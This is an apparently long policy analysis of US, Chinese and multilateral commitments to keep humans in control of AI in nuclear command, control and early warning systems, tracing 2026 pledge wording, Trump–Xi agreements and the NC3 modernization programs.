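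The government had almost certainly released the report by April 30, although the Arms Control Association dates it to May. On May 1, Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw told the conference that the United States had "recently released" the report and had held an event the day before to discuss it (United States, 2026).

| 2022 Nuclear Posture Review | 2026 national report | Effect of the change |
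|---|---|---|
| "In all cases", at the start of the sentence | "in all cases", between dashes | More emphasis, same reach |
| "maintain" | "retain" | None of substance |
| "all actions critical to informing and executing" | "informing and executing" | The promise no longer attaches to each critical action |
| "decisions by the President" | "the President's decisions" | None |
| "initiate and terminate" | "initiate or terminate" | Slightly clearer |

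The words "in all cases" were in the original 2022 sentence, and General Cotton repeated them to the Senate in March 2025. They can look like an addition because the Arms Control Association's quotation of the 2022 sentence begins just after them. Moving them to the middle of the sentence does not expand what the promise covers.

The change from "and" to "or" is a small improvement. A strained reading of the 2022 text would have limited the pledge to decisions that both started and ended nuclear use. No one seems to have read it that way, but the new wording rules that reading out.

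The loss of "all actions critical to" is harder to assess, because the new sentence no longer limits the pledge to the critical steps, but it also no longer requires a person at every one of them.

The promise is arguably broader if the limit is gone, because people must then be in the loop for everything that informs the president, and no official can excuse a system by calling its work uncritical. Taken literally, that would forbid automation long used in missile warning, such as software that deletes duplicate messages. The administration very likely did not mean to promise this. Officials will have to exempt some routine steps, and the sentence does not specify which.

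The case that the pledge has shrunk is stronger. Suppose one program identifies a missile launch, another predicts where the missile will land, and a third writes a summary, which an officer reads and passes to the president. Under the 2022 text, if identifying the launch is a critical action, a person has to be in the loop at that step. Under the 2026 text, a lawyer could argue that the officer is "a human in the loop" for informing the president, and that one is enough. The same argument applies to execution, so software could write and send the launch order by itself as long as crews still turned the keys.

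Both texts cover decisions to start and to stop nuclear use, as well as the work before and after those decisions. The 2026 requirement is looser, though, because it is less definite about how many of the steps need a person. The practical loss is probably modest, since the Biden administration never said publicly who would decide which actions were critical. Still, members of Congress have lost wording they could use to ask a precise question about any new system.

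In October 2025 the acting US representative to the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva, set out to make the commitment "very clear" and used both "all actions critical to" and "initiate and terminate", according to the encyclopedia article *Nuclear command and control*. Someone therefore rewrote the clumsy sentence during the following six months, perhaps only to shorten it. Yeaw did not mention human control or AI in his speech on May 1, so he was evidently not trying to draw attention to a new position.

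The wording the national report kept matters more than the wording it dropped. The report again covers informing the president and carrying out his orders, whereas in February a Pentagon official had told The Washington Post only that people would be in the loop for decisions on whether to use nuclear weapons. Colby's praise for first-term policy also seems not to have been a way of discarding the pledge, because the administration can hardly have taken the report's sentence on the pledge from the 2018 Review.

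### How much a national report counts

The nuclear-weapon states submit these reports under a political commitment from the 2010 review conference, where the treaty's members agreed on an action plan that included regular reporting on disarmament. In 2013, the nuclear-weapon states agreed on a standard format. The UK government's *UK National Report for the 11th Review Conference* cites both agreements as its basis and describes what Britain did to meet its treaty obligations and commitments between 2022 and 2026.

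A national report describes a country's policies, and a sentence in it does not become part of the treaty. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* uses the term "nuclear risk reduction" for information exchanges, operational constraints and transparency measures that are less formal than arms control. The pledge fits that description and did not need the Senate's consent.

Even so, the report carries more weight than the previous year's statements by a commander and an unnamed official. It states the position of the US government as a whole to the other members of a treaty that nearly every country has joined. The administration has also tried to get diplomatic credit for it. Yeaw listed the report, along with the published defense and security strategies, as evidence that the United States was being open about its nuclear policy and taking its disarmament obligations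 seriously. Disowning a sentence in the report would now embarrass the government.

In another respect, the national report counts for less than a Nuclear Posture Review, because diplomats write it for other diplomats. The Pentagon writes a Review partly for its own planners, who then revise their guidance to match. A planner at STRATCOM or an engineer working on a warning system might never read the national report and would have no instruction to act on it.

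### The conference and the language on AI

The conference lasted from April 28 to May 22 and ended without an agreed document, the third in a row to do so. The United States blocked agreement in 2015 and Russia did in 2022, according to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*. This time the obstacle was apparently a passage about Iran's nuclear program that the United States insisted on including, as the Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) reported on the last day.

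AI was among the delegates' worries. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* lists the destabilizing effects of new technologies such as AI alongside attacks on nuclear facilities and the danger of nuclear use in current wars. Governments did not necessarily come close to agreeing on a clause about AI. The chair had cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles to try to save it. The Arms Control Association describes the final draft as a modest text that reaffirmed commitments from 1995, 2000 and 2010, and sums up the result as "no new commitments". A text cut that far is unlikely to have contained a new promise on AI, though an earlier, longer draft may have.

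The United States would probably have resisted a strong clause. Its *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025) had called efforts to control AI through the UN or other global bodies "counterproductive" and said that AI governance must respect national sovereignty. With no agreed document, each country's promise appeared only in its own report.

Those reports differ a good deal. In its report, Russia claims that human judgment plays "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons", with strict oversight by the country's leaders. This sounds broader than the American sentence but does not mention warning, advice or the carrying out of orders. France refers to its 2022 joint paper with Britain and the United States, and so keeps the phrase "all actions critical to", which the United States drops from its own report.

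### The nuclear strategy review

The classified work that Colby mentioned in March became the "nuclear strategy review". Robert Kadlec, the assistant secretary of defense responsible for nuclear deterrence, described it to a House subcommittee on March 17. Liang reports that Colby's office and STRATCOM would conduct it together. They would examine how to deter Russia and China at the same time, whether the planned weapons were sufficient and arriving fast enough, and whether the United States needed more options for using nuclear weapons in a regional war. Kadlec expected those options to use existing warheads and delivery systems.

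In *Trump's Nuclear Review*, Edelman, Creedon and colleagues (2026), five specialists who had taken part in earlier reviews under both parties, called the review a "close hold mini review" but expected it to have significant effects. They urged the Pentagon to include the military's Joint Staff and the agency that builds the warheads. They wanted somewhat larger strategic forces and more regional weapons. They also told participants not to discard options they thought a president would dislike, since "only a President can decide what is and is not acceptable". Their advice does not mention AI or the systems that would inform the president's choice.

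Colby and Admiral Richard Correll, by then the commander of STRATCOM, gave a preview on August 5 at the command's annual symposium in Nebraska. Colby described "a review or sort of relook at the employment guidance" that dealt largely with the responsibilities of the STRATCOM commander and the authorities of the defense secretary. He said the Pentagon would not release it publicly, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon wants ‘expanding options’ for nuclear weapons, officials say* (2026). He was more worried about a regional war in which one side used a few nuclear weapons and the fighting escalated than about a massive attack on the United States.

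Colby wanted "rationally employable, limited options" for such a war. Liang (2026), in *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push*, thinks this probably means buying more types of tactical nuclear weapons, which have shorter ranges and smaller yields. NBC News had reported the same day that the review would also put less emphasis on damage limitation, the requirement that US forces be able to destroy most of an enemy's nuclear weapons before it can launch them. The Arms Control Association opposes adding tactical weapons but would welcome less emphasis on damage limitation, because it believes the requirement gives Russia and China a reason to launch early in a crisis.

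Correll told reporters that the aim was to give the president more options and "decision space for any conceivable escalation scenario". He and Colby both said that declaratory policy had not changed. Neither official appears to have raised AI or the human role in these remarks, and the published previews of the review mention neither, so that assurance does not settle anything about human control.

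This is weak evidence that the review omits the subject, because officials gave only an outline and wanted to talk about weapons. Even if the drafters never discuss AI, the review could affect the pledge because it will lead to new nuclear employment guidance. If the pledge is in the 2024 guidance, the drafters of the next version could keep it, reword it as it was in the national report, or leave it out.

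Limited options would also change the kind of decision the pledge protects. Correll described a range of possible moves from non-explosive weapons through conventional ones to "some kind of limited nuclear exchange". In a regional war, a president might have hours or days to choose, which would leave more room for human judgment than a missile attack does. But a president weighing a small nuclear strike would rely on information from more sources, including reports about the conventional battle, some of them perhaps from software outside the nuclear command system. The 2026 wording does not prompt officials to ask which of those programs are critical.

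The public may learn little about the result. The law requires that Congress receive a summary of new guidance 60 days before the changes take effect, as Liang notes. In its August newsletter, the Arms Control Association (2026) warned that a full public statement of the new approach may never come and that the description sent to Congress may be muted. Members of Congress could still ask whether the guidance requires a human in the loop, and for which actions.

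The work was apparently still going on in the autumn. Raw Story's *Panic as Pentagon quietly moves to expand Trump's 'nuclear options'* (2026) reported on October 2 that Colby had recently said the department was working to increase the options available to Trump. The administration does not seem to have announced by early December that the review was complete, and Colby had already ruled out publishing it.

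### Whether the pledge is a formal commitment

The Arms Control Association describes the sentence in the national report as a reaffirmation of existing policy. It counts the United States among the five NPT nuclear-weapon states that have "announced or made commitments" to human control, and sees a "broad but loose consensus" among them. Perry World House (2026), a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, takes a different view. In a November paper launching a project on AI and nuclear risk, it wrote that governments have found it fairly easy to disavow an algorithm that launches nuclear weapons by itself, but "have not yet made formal commitments to renounce such AI applications".

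Much of the disagreement comes from the word "formal". If a formal commitment is one that binds a state under international law, Perry World House is right, because no treaty requires human control. The Arms Control Association does not really dispute this. In an editorial, it urges the nuclear-armed states to negotiate "a binding declaration" on the subject, which would be unnecessary if their present promises already bound them.

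If "formal" only means official, written and addressed to other governments, Perry World House overstates its case. The United States put the pledge in a Nuclear Posture Review, in a joint paper with two allies and then in its national report, all of which other governments can cite. Section 1638 of the fiscal 2025 defense act is even more formal because it is a statute, but it is weakly worded and covers only execution.

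A narrower point also supports Perry World House, which wrote about renouncing uses of AI. Neither the 2022 sentence nor the 2026 one mentions AI. The United States has promised to keep a person involved, which implies a ban on launch by an algorithm but doesn't state one. This difference hardly matters for the decision to launch. It matters more for warning and advice, where a government can keep a person in the process and still let software do most of the judging. The White House had an explicit rule about AI from October 2024 until Trump rescinded it in June 2026. The center's description therefore fit American policy better in November 2026 than a year earlier.

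On the whole, the Arms Control Association's reading better describes what the administration did in its report. The pledge is an official but not legally binding commitment that its makers have repeated. "Reaffirmed" is slightly generous because it doesn't reflect the missing phrase.

On July 16, Nobel laureates and policy experts brought together by the Vatican went further, calling for a treaty against the "reckless" integration of AI into nuclear weapons operations. Their Rome Declaration also said that an automated system should never make the final decision to launch. More than 200 people had taken part in the discussions, including AI specialists from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

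Perry World House argues that armed forces absorb AI slowly enough for such agreements to remain useful, and that the common objection that AI changes too fast for diplomats to keep up is exaggerated. It adds that much military AI has commercial origins, so negotiators could refer to testing standards that are already partly public without exposing secret programs. The argument about slow adoption is more convincing for launch systems, which take years to build, than for the software around them. An intelligence analyst can start using a new language model in an afternoon, and what the analyst writes with it may reach the president.

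## What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen. Before these meetings, the two countries' only joint position on AI and nuclear weapons was apparently the 2024 Lima statement, in which Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. After the third meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a much wider agreement on military AI as a whole. Neither government seems to have published it.

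### Beijing in May

China raised AI as a general area for cooperation when Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, but the two leaders did not discuss it in depth and their officials held no talks on it afterward, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington research institute. CNAS urged Trump to begin with nuclear weapons when he went to Beijing, by reaffirming human control and having working-level experts discuss AI in nuclear operations.

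The British institute Chatham House similarly suggested in *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) that reaffirming the Lima commitment could help the NPT review conference, which was then meeting in New York. It also proposed an AI hotline and talks on handling AI errors that might escalate a crisis.

In Beijing, Trump and Xi agreed on a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). Nuclear specialists usually use "strategic stability" to mean that neither side has a reason to strike first. The White House used the phrase more loosely, in a list of agreements meant to reassure businesses and consumers.

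They also agreed that their governments would start a dialogue on AI. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), from CISS, a security research center at Tsinghua University in Beijing, describes their exchanges on the subject as constructive. The first session took months to arrange. According to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026), officials were still settling the dates in July for talks in September, which would be the first US–China dialogue on AI under the Trump administration.

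Neither Trump nor Xi appears to have repeated the Lima statement on human control when they met in Beijing in May, though the evidence is indirect. A September Reuters report on new proposals for human control traced the principle to Biden and Xi in 2024. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) also used the Lima text for a comparison. Both would have had good reason to cite a statement by Trump and Xi if there had been one.

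The omission probably did not mean that the United States objected to the principle, because about two weeks earlier the administration had restated its own, stricter pledge in its national report to the NPT conference.

### Washington in September

Shortly before Xi's state visit, Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's New York offices. According to Lonergan, American officials proposed a dialogue through which the two countries would notify each other of AI incidents that affected national security. Bessent said he wanted to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes these exchanges as part of consultations on economic and trade issues, which helps to explain why a Treasury secretary became the main American spokesman on military AI.

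Xi visited the United States from September 23 to 25, and the two governments gave similar accounts of what the leaders agreed on AI. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which Lonergan quotes, lists a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" between the countries on risks and benefits, and a communication channel for SI incidents. Super Intelligence is the administration's name for AI of every kind. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the same two measures.

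The Chinese list uses "AI" throughout, although Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reported that the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". The two governments also differed slightly on timing, with the White House promising the next exchange "by" November and China "in" November.

China's readout of the leaders' meeting also included a statement that AI "must be kept under human control". Lonergan thinks this echoes the Lima statement, but both governments published that one, and it was specifically about nuclear weapons. The September sentence covers all AI, so it gives little idea of what either military would have to do. It also does not appear among the eight agreed outcomes Xinhua listed or in the passages Lonergan quotes from the White House. It is safer to treat it as China's position than as something Trump accepted.

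The incident channel could matter more for nuclear decisions. If one country's AI system interfered with the other's nuclear command network, the second government might have only minutes to decide whether this was an attack. If the first government could explain at once that its software had malfunctioned, the other leader's advisers would have information beyond their own sensors, though they would have to decide whether to believe it.

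China may not respond that quickly. Carla Freeman, of Johns Hopkins University, points out that Chinese officials refused American calls during the dispute over a Chinese "spy balloon" in February 2023. She argues that no Chinese official wants to talk to Washington until top leaders have settled on a response, which can take days. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), a Reuters story, cites her doubts about the two militaries' existing hotline. The new channel will have the same weakness unless Beijing lets the officials who run it speak without waiting for instructions.

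Neither government seems to have explained what counts as an incident or who would answer a call. Separately, the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua. It could be useful in a nuclear crisis whether or not AI caused it.

### Shenzhen in November

On November 11, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quoted Bessent as saying that the two countries had launched the new dialogue. Neither government appears to have published any results by early December, so it is unclear whether the November exchange took place as planned and whether anyone raised nuclear weapons.

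Trump and Xi met again on November 19, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". He counted the agreement among the major achievements of Trump's trip, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

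The other accounts of the meeting are vaguer. Trump said he and Xi had agreed that AI guardrails were good, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi called on both countries to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". It presents this as Xi's view of what the countries should do, and does not mention military action or nuclear weapons. The White House does not seem to have issued a fact sheet that would settle the wording.

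None of this contradicts Bessent's account. China would have had little difficulty accepting the principle, since its disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, had told a UN meeting in June that weapons should remain under human control. Trump and Xi probably said something like what Bessent described. Their officials are much less likely to have negotiated a text, because Bessent worded the agreement differently each time he explained it in the same interview, and governments usually publish wording they have agreed on.

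Bessent had taken a leading part in the AI talks, so he was well placed to describe them. But he has no authority over the armed forces, and his television remarks did not require the Pentagon to change anything. Only an instruction from the president or the defense secretary would do that.

### What Bessent's account covers

One version requires human involvement in "any" military decision that AI makes. The next requires it only for "major military actions". Later in the interview, Bessent said that no "major military operation" should be "launched without a human being involved". The first version would require human involvement when a drone chooses between two routes, but the other two might not require it even when the drone attacks.

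Using a nuclear weapon is a major military action on any sensible reading, so all three versions cover a nuclear launch without naming it. Their main advance over the 2024 Lima sentence is that they also cover conventional attacks and perhaps cyberattacks.

The weakness is the word "involved", which requires less than "control", the word used in Lima, and much less than the US phrase "in the loop". An officer who watched a screen while software chose the targets and the timing would be "involved", at least in ordinary English.

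The word "launched" is also a problem, because a president who ordered the first strike of a war would have been involved in launching the operation, even if software then decided on every later strike. This matters more now that the Pentagon wants additional limited nuclear options, which a president might use one at a time. It also matters in conventional war. China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote in September that AI had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one, and cited AI-directed strikes in the US-Israeli war with Iran.

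| Statement | What it asks of people | What it covers | Names nuclear weapons? | Who published it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Control | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Yes | Both governments |
| US national report, April 2026 | To be "in the loop" | Informing and executing the president's decisions to start or stop nuclear use | Yes | The United States, for itself |
| Washington, September 2026 | Control | All AI | No | China |
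| Shenzhen, November 2026, Chinese readout | Control | All AI | No | China |
| Shenzhen, November 2026, Bessent | To be "involved" | Military decisions, or major military actions | No | Nobody, apparently; Bessent described it on television |

Like the Lima sentence, Bessent's account does not cover informing a leader, since judging that missiles are coming is not itself a military action.

Taken literally, the agreement could also restrict the AI-enabled missile defense that the Pentagon wants, because shooting down a large Chinese salvo would surely be a major military action. American officials would presumably argue that a person was involved because someone had switched the defenses on, and China could make the same argument about its own systems.

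For nuclear weapons, the Lima sentence remains the better of the two commitments. Nobody has withdrawn it, and Bessent's account is compatible with it. But Trump does not seem to have endorsed it publicly in any of his three meetings with Xi, so an American diplomat who wanted to hold China to human control over nuclear use would still have to quote Xi's statement with Biden.

### The declaration with Putin

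On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump and Xi also met Russian President Vladimir Putin, and the three issued a short joint declaration. The full text, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four points and does not mention AI. The first three concern reform of the United Nations, supplies of petroleum products, and the immunity of state officials from international courts. In the fourth, the leaders reaffirm that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

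Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first endorsed the sentence about nuclear war in 1985, and the five nuclear powers that the NPT recognizes did so again in January 2022, shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine (Arms Control Today, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026). The promise of talks is new for these three countries. If the talks take place, they would be a natural setting for discussing human control, because the officials involved would presumably know how nuclear forces work, which trade negotiators may not. Russia argued at the United Nations in 2025 that the nuclear powers should discuss AI in command systems among themselves first.

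The declaration seems unlikely to achieve much soon. It sets no timetable, and Putin told reporters that it had no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply with it. Reuters reported that Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, called the sentence on nuclear war "positive" but said the world needed "much more than rhetoric". China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, promised only that the three countries would keep coordinating at working level.

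Earlier nuclear talks also ended over other disputes. American and Chinese officials last met on nuclear arms control in November 2023, and China then declined to continue because of American arms transfers to Taiwan. The United States held three meetings with Russia under Biden, then broke off the dialogue over the invasion of Ukraine. In 2026, American and Chinese officials met quietly on the sidelines of other gatherings, but according to Arms Control Today, the subject was an American allegation that China had resumed nuclear testing.

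The magazine noted one change in China's position. Xi's statement for the summit omitted China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts to their arsenals before China will negotiate. That morning, Trump told Fox News that China would stop building if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons, and that a country needs "only about ten". If the dialogue turns into a negotiation over warhead numbers, the human role in nuclear decisions could easily drop off the agenda.

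### Proposals for a more specific promise

Two weeks before the Washington summit, American specialist Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Chinese specialist Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University each proposed much more precise commitments than the leaders later made. Their proposals appeared in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. Both take part in an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and CISS have run since 2019.

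Jiang proposed red lines that would prohibit AI from independently deciding to use nuclear weapons and from attacking nuclear command systems on its own. He also wanted to protect energy, finance and healthcare systems. Sisson focused on cyberattacks and argued that only humans should have the authority to start an AI-enabled attack on the other country's nuclear command system or strategically important infrastructure. She warned that an autonomous program could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and that the victim might be unable to tell whether the attack was accidental or ordered.

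The cyber rules would protect the data and communications used in nuclear decisions, which a ban on automated launch does not cover. Even with officers at every warning center and a person turning every launch key, hostile software could feed the officers false data or cut them off from the president. The American pledge governs only how the United States uses its own people and machines, so it cannot prevent such foreign interference.

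Jiang also called for a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries could not use the same words to justify different levels of autonomy. Bessent's account shows why this is necessary. An American official might take "a human being involved" to mean a crew that must act before a missile can leave its silo, while a Chinese official might take it to mean a commander who activated a system that morning, and both could sincerely believe the two countries had made the same promise.

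Jiang's last proposal was a military hotline for AI incidents. In such an incident, one country's defensive software might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country might mistake the response for an attack. The exchange could then move too fast for the people in charge of both systems to control. September's incident channel resembles his idea, though neither government has said that its armed forces will operate it.

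CISS has published further proposals from the Chinese side. The two countries could sponsor joint statements at the United Nations on human control over nuclear weapons, and could later extend the principle to other weapons with a strong deterrent effect. Specialists could begin to define those weapons in unofficial meetings. The most practical suggestion is to divide nuclear systems and conflict scenarios into separate steps of deployment and decision-making, and look for the risks AI creates at each step.

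That exercise would force both governments to consider which actions are critical enough to need a person, a question that Washington has left open since 2022. Like the American pledge, the Chinese text leaves room for AI in nuclear command systems. It calls a complete ban unrealistic and says both sides should consider the benefits.

Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) gives a reason to seek agreements on AI in nuclear weapons now. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor, and the center doubts that governments can rebuild treaties of that kind among three nuclear "peers". It thinks agreements on AI and nuclear weapons together might be easier to reach than most other agreements on either subject. Its new project will look for measures that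 Beijing and political leaders of different kinds in Washington might accept.

Neither government has publicly endorsed the ideas in the Brookings paper, and it is unclear who in Washington would negotiate them. China's Foreign Ministry handles AI in its arms control department, alongside nuclear weapons and missiles. In the United States, the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon share the work, and in 2026 the Treasury secretary was the one explaining it in public.

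### An agreement that nobody can check

Lonergan observes that the dialogue and the incident channel are not arms control because they include no means of enforcement or verification. The same is true of what Bessent described. Satellite images can show how many missile silos a country has, but not whether an officer or a program judged a warning to be genuine. To check that, inspectors would need access to the most secret parts of a country's nuclear forces, and engineers could install different software after the inspectors left.

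This objection is decisive if the aim is to catch a government that cheats. None of the proposals would do that, and a shared definition would only help such a government work out what to fake.

Lonergan judges the 2026 measures by a lower standard, as confidence-building measures. These are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and help them avoid a war neither intends. By that standard, an agreement can be useful when both governments intend to keep it but may misread each other. That is plausibly the case here, since neither has shown any wish to let software start a nuclear war. As early as 2021, China recognized in a position paper that military AI could worsen strategic miscalculation.

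Even this modest benefit requires a written text. Officials can train people to follow a written definition, ask the other side how it applies the definition, and object to specific departures from it. They can do very little with three differing sentences from a television interview. Jiang's definition and the step-by-step study in the CISS proposals would therefore add more than the two leaders affirming human control again.

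Other disputes between the two countries could also end the talks. Bessent insisted that competition over AI would not affect the military understanding, and the meeting in Shenzhen went ahead three days after the Commerce Department moved to tighten limits on China's access to advanced chips. But China argues that AI safety must not become a pretext for technological barriers, and it has previously abandoned nuclear talks over an unrelated dispute.

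Trump and Xi are due to meet for a fourth time in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. AsiaOne reports that cuts in import duties and the future of the two countries' tariff truce will probably be left for that meeting.

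## What AI is planned to do in the modernized nuclear command system

The Pentagon is replacing much of the equipment that warns a president of an attack and carries out an order, so the pledge will have to apply to the new equipment. Officials have said a lot about the satellites and aircraft they are buying, but very little about the software. They have ruled out AI for one task, deciding whether to use nuclear weapons. They have spoken in favor of using AI for warning and advice but have not named any programs.

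### What the Pentagon is replacing, and why

Most American nuclear capabilities date from the Cold War, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. The equipment is wearing out, and the threats to it have changed. The Congressional Research Service cites US intelligence assessments that Russia and China are developing weapons that could disrupt or destroy American satellites. Some members of Congress also doubt that the nuclear command system could keep working during a cyberattack.

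Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara told a House subcommittee on April 22, 2026, that the network has more than 150 systems (*FY27 Budget Request for Nuclear Forces and Atomic Energy Defense Activities*). The Department of the Air Force, which includes the Space Force, manages about three-quarters of them. Other estimates put the total at 250, presumably because they count smaller components separately.

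Kadlec (2026), in *Statement of Dr. Robert Kadlec*, told the same subcommittee that the modernization aims for survivability, endurability and redundancy. The system has to survive an attack, keep running afterward and have more than one way of doing every essential job. Neither Kadlec nor Gebara mentioned AI in his written statement.

The Air Force began deploying the current warning satellites, the Space-Based Infrared System, in 2011. Their replacement, Next-Generation Overhead Persistent Infrared, will have satellites in high orbits over the equator and in orbits over the poles. The Air Force's head of space acquisition called it a "bridge" in 2024, because the service eventually wants many more satellites in low and medium orbits. The ground radars will remain in use and be upgraded periodically.

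Hardened communications satellites carry conference calls between leaders as well as orders to the forces. According to Gebara, the Pentagon finished moving from the 1980s Milstar satellites to the Advanced Extremely High Frequency (AEHF) constellation in 2025. The Space Force is developing a successor to AEHF.

Two kinds of aircraft would keep the system going if an attack destroyed the command centers on the ground. The E-4B, a modified Boeing 747, is a flying headquarters for the president and the defense secretary. The Navy's E-6B, a modified Boeing 707, relays orders to submarines, partly through an antenna five miles long. Officers on board can also launch the land-based missiles, a mission called Looking Glass.

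The Pentagon is dividing the E-6B's work between two services. The Navy's new E-130J, a modified C-130 transport, will only relay orders to submarines. In November 2025, the deputy defense secretary assigned the Air Force to replace Looking Glass. Trevithick (2026), in *Navy’s New ‘Doomsday Plane’ Delayed*, reports that the Air Force might add this mission to the E-4C, the successor to the E-4B, and that some of the work might move to satellites.

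According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), the Navy has delayed its first production decision on the E-130J by about a year, and contractors are having to make existing equipment lighter so that the smaller aircraft can carry it. The Navy withheld the unit cost and the number of aircraft, but GAO lists the software cost as $689 million, or 3.03 percent of the total, which implies that the whole program will cost almost $23 billion.

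Sentinel, the new land-based missile, will come with new silos, launch centers and command links. The program breached a legal cost limit in January 2024, and the Air Force has been restructuring it since. Program officials told GAO that software development was a high risk. Programmers had written about 18 percent of the code, and the total had barely grown since late 2024 because the team had gone back to work on requirements. The program also had no approved cybersecurity strategy, and engineers were still designing the launch centers. So in principle, the Air Force has yet to decide what software will do in those centers, although no official has proposed using AI there.

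| Part of the system | In service now | Replacement | Latest public schedule | Fiscal 2026 request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning satellites | Space-Based Infrared System | Next-Generation Overhead Persistent Infrared, then many satellites in lower orbits | In development | $3.5 billion, plus $9.4 billion from the 2025 budget reconciliation law |
| Protected communications | AEHF | Evolved Strategic Satellite Communications | In development | $1.3 billion |
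| Airborne command post | E-4B | E-4C | Testing since August 2025; the E-4B nears retirement in the 2030s | $1.8 billion |
| Relay to submarines | E-6B, until fiscal 2038 at the latest | E-130J | Production decision in April 2029 | $1.2 billion |
| Airborne missile launch (Looking Glass) | E-6B | Looking Glass-Next | Early planning | Not separately stated |
| Land-based missile and launch centers | Minuteman III | Sentinel | Development restart planned for December 2026, fielding in the early 2030s | Outside the NC3 figures |

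In the latest overall estimate, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2025) put the cost of modernizing command, control, communications and early warning at $79 billion from 2025 through 2034, about a twelfth of the $946 billion it expected the country to spend on nuclear forces. Including the cost of running existing systems brings the NC3 total to $154 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service. Neither figure seems to include a share of the $129 billion that CBO set aside for cost growth across all nuclear programs. CBO's estimate also predates the Air Force's takeover of the Looking Glass replacement and the latest E-130J delay, so the cost could well be higher.

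### What General Cotton said in October 2024

General Anthony Cotton, then the commander of STRATCOM, gave the fullest official account of AI's place in the new system in a speech to military information-technology staff in Omaha on October 28, 2024 (Cotton, 2024, *2024 Department of Defense Intelligence Information System worldwide conference keynote address*). He said that STRATCOM was moving its old command systems onto modern equipment, investing in secure cloud computing, and developing "human-led decision support tools" that use AI to help leaders respond to complicated events when time is short. He did not name a tool, contractor, budget or delivery date.

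In his October speech, Cotton said AI would supply information and analysis, but "we must never allow artificial intelligence to make those decisions for us". Two months earlier, The Washington Times (2024) reported, he had told reporters that STRATCOM had no plans for a real version of WOPR, the computer that runs an automated launch system in the film *WarGames*. The speech still alarmed some people on social media. In November he complained that they had wrongly understood him to want AI to make the decision to "go nuclear", when he wanted it to help people sort through data, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *STRATCOM Boss* (2024).

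Accounts of the speech differ on where one sentence ends, which affects its meaning. Breaking Defense's *AI has role to play in protecting American nuclear C2 systems* (2024) and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI ‘Will Enhance’ Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss* (2024) both quote Cotton as wanting a human in the loop "to maximize the adoption" of AI, which would make human control partly a way to get more AI into the system. STRATCOM's transcript ends the sentence after "in the loop", and the next sentence says that the way to maximize adoption is to become a "data-centric organization". A transcriber chose that punctuation, so it does not prove what Cotton meant, but it fits better with the passage that follows, which is all about data.

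The main obstacle he described was data. He said STRATCOM had "a long way to go" because its information came in incompatible formats and new systems took a long time to win security approval. This suggests that much of the AI he described was still an ambition in late 2024.

Cotton also asked for research into how AI might go wrong in this setting, including errors that cascade from one model to another, unexpected behavior, and the "indirect integration of AI into nuclear decision-making processes". Few officials have acknowledged the last problem so openly.

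### Sensor data and warning

Software has processed warning data for decades, but it is unclear whether any of it now learns from examples instead of following written rules. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command Control Communications* (2025) treats some AI tools as already in use in nuclear command systems and predicts that modern machine learning will become more common there. It covers nuclear-armed countries in general. No American official quoted here has said that a machine-learning program helps detect missiles for NORAD or STRATCOM.

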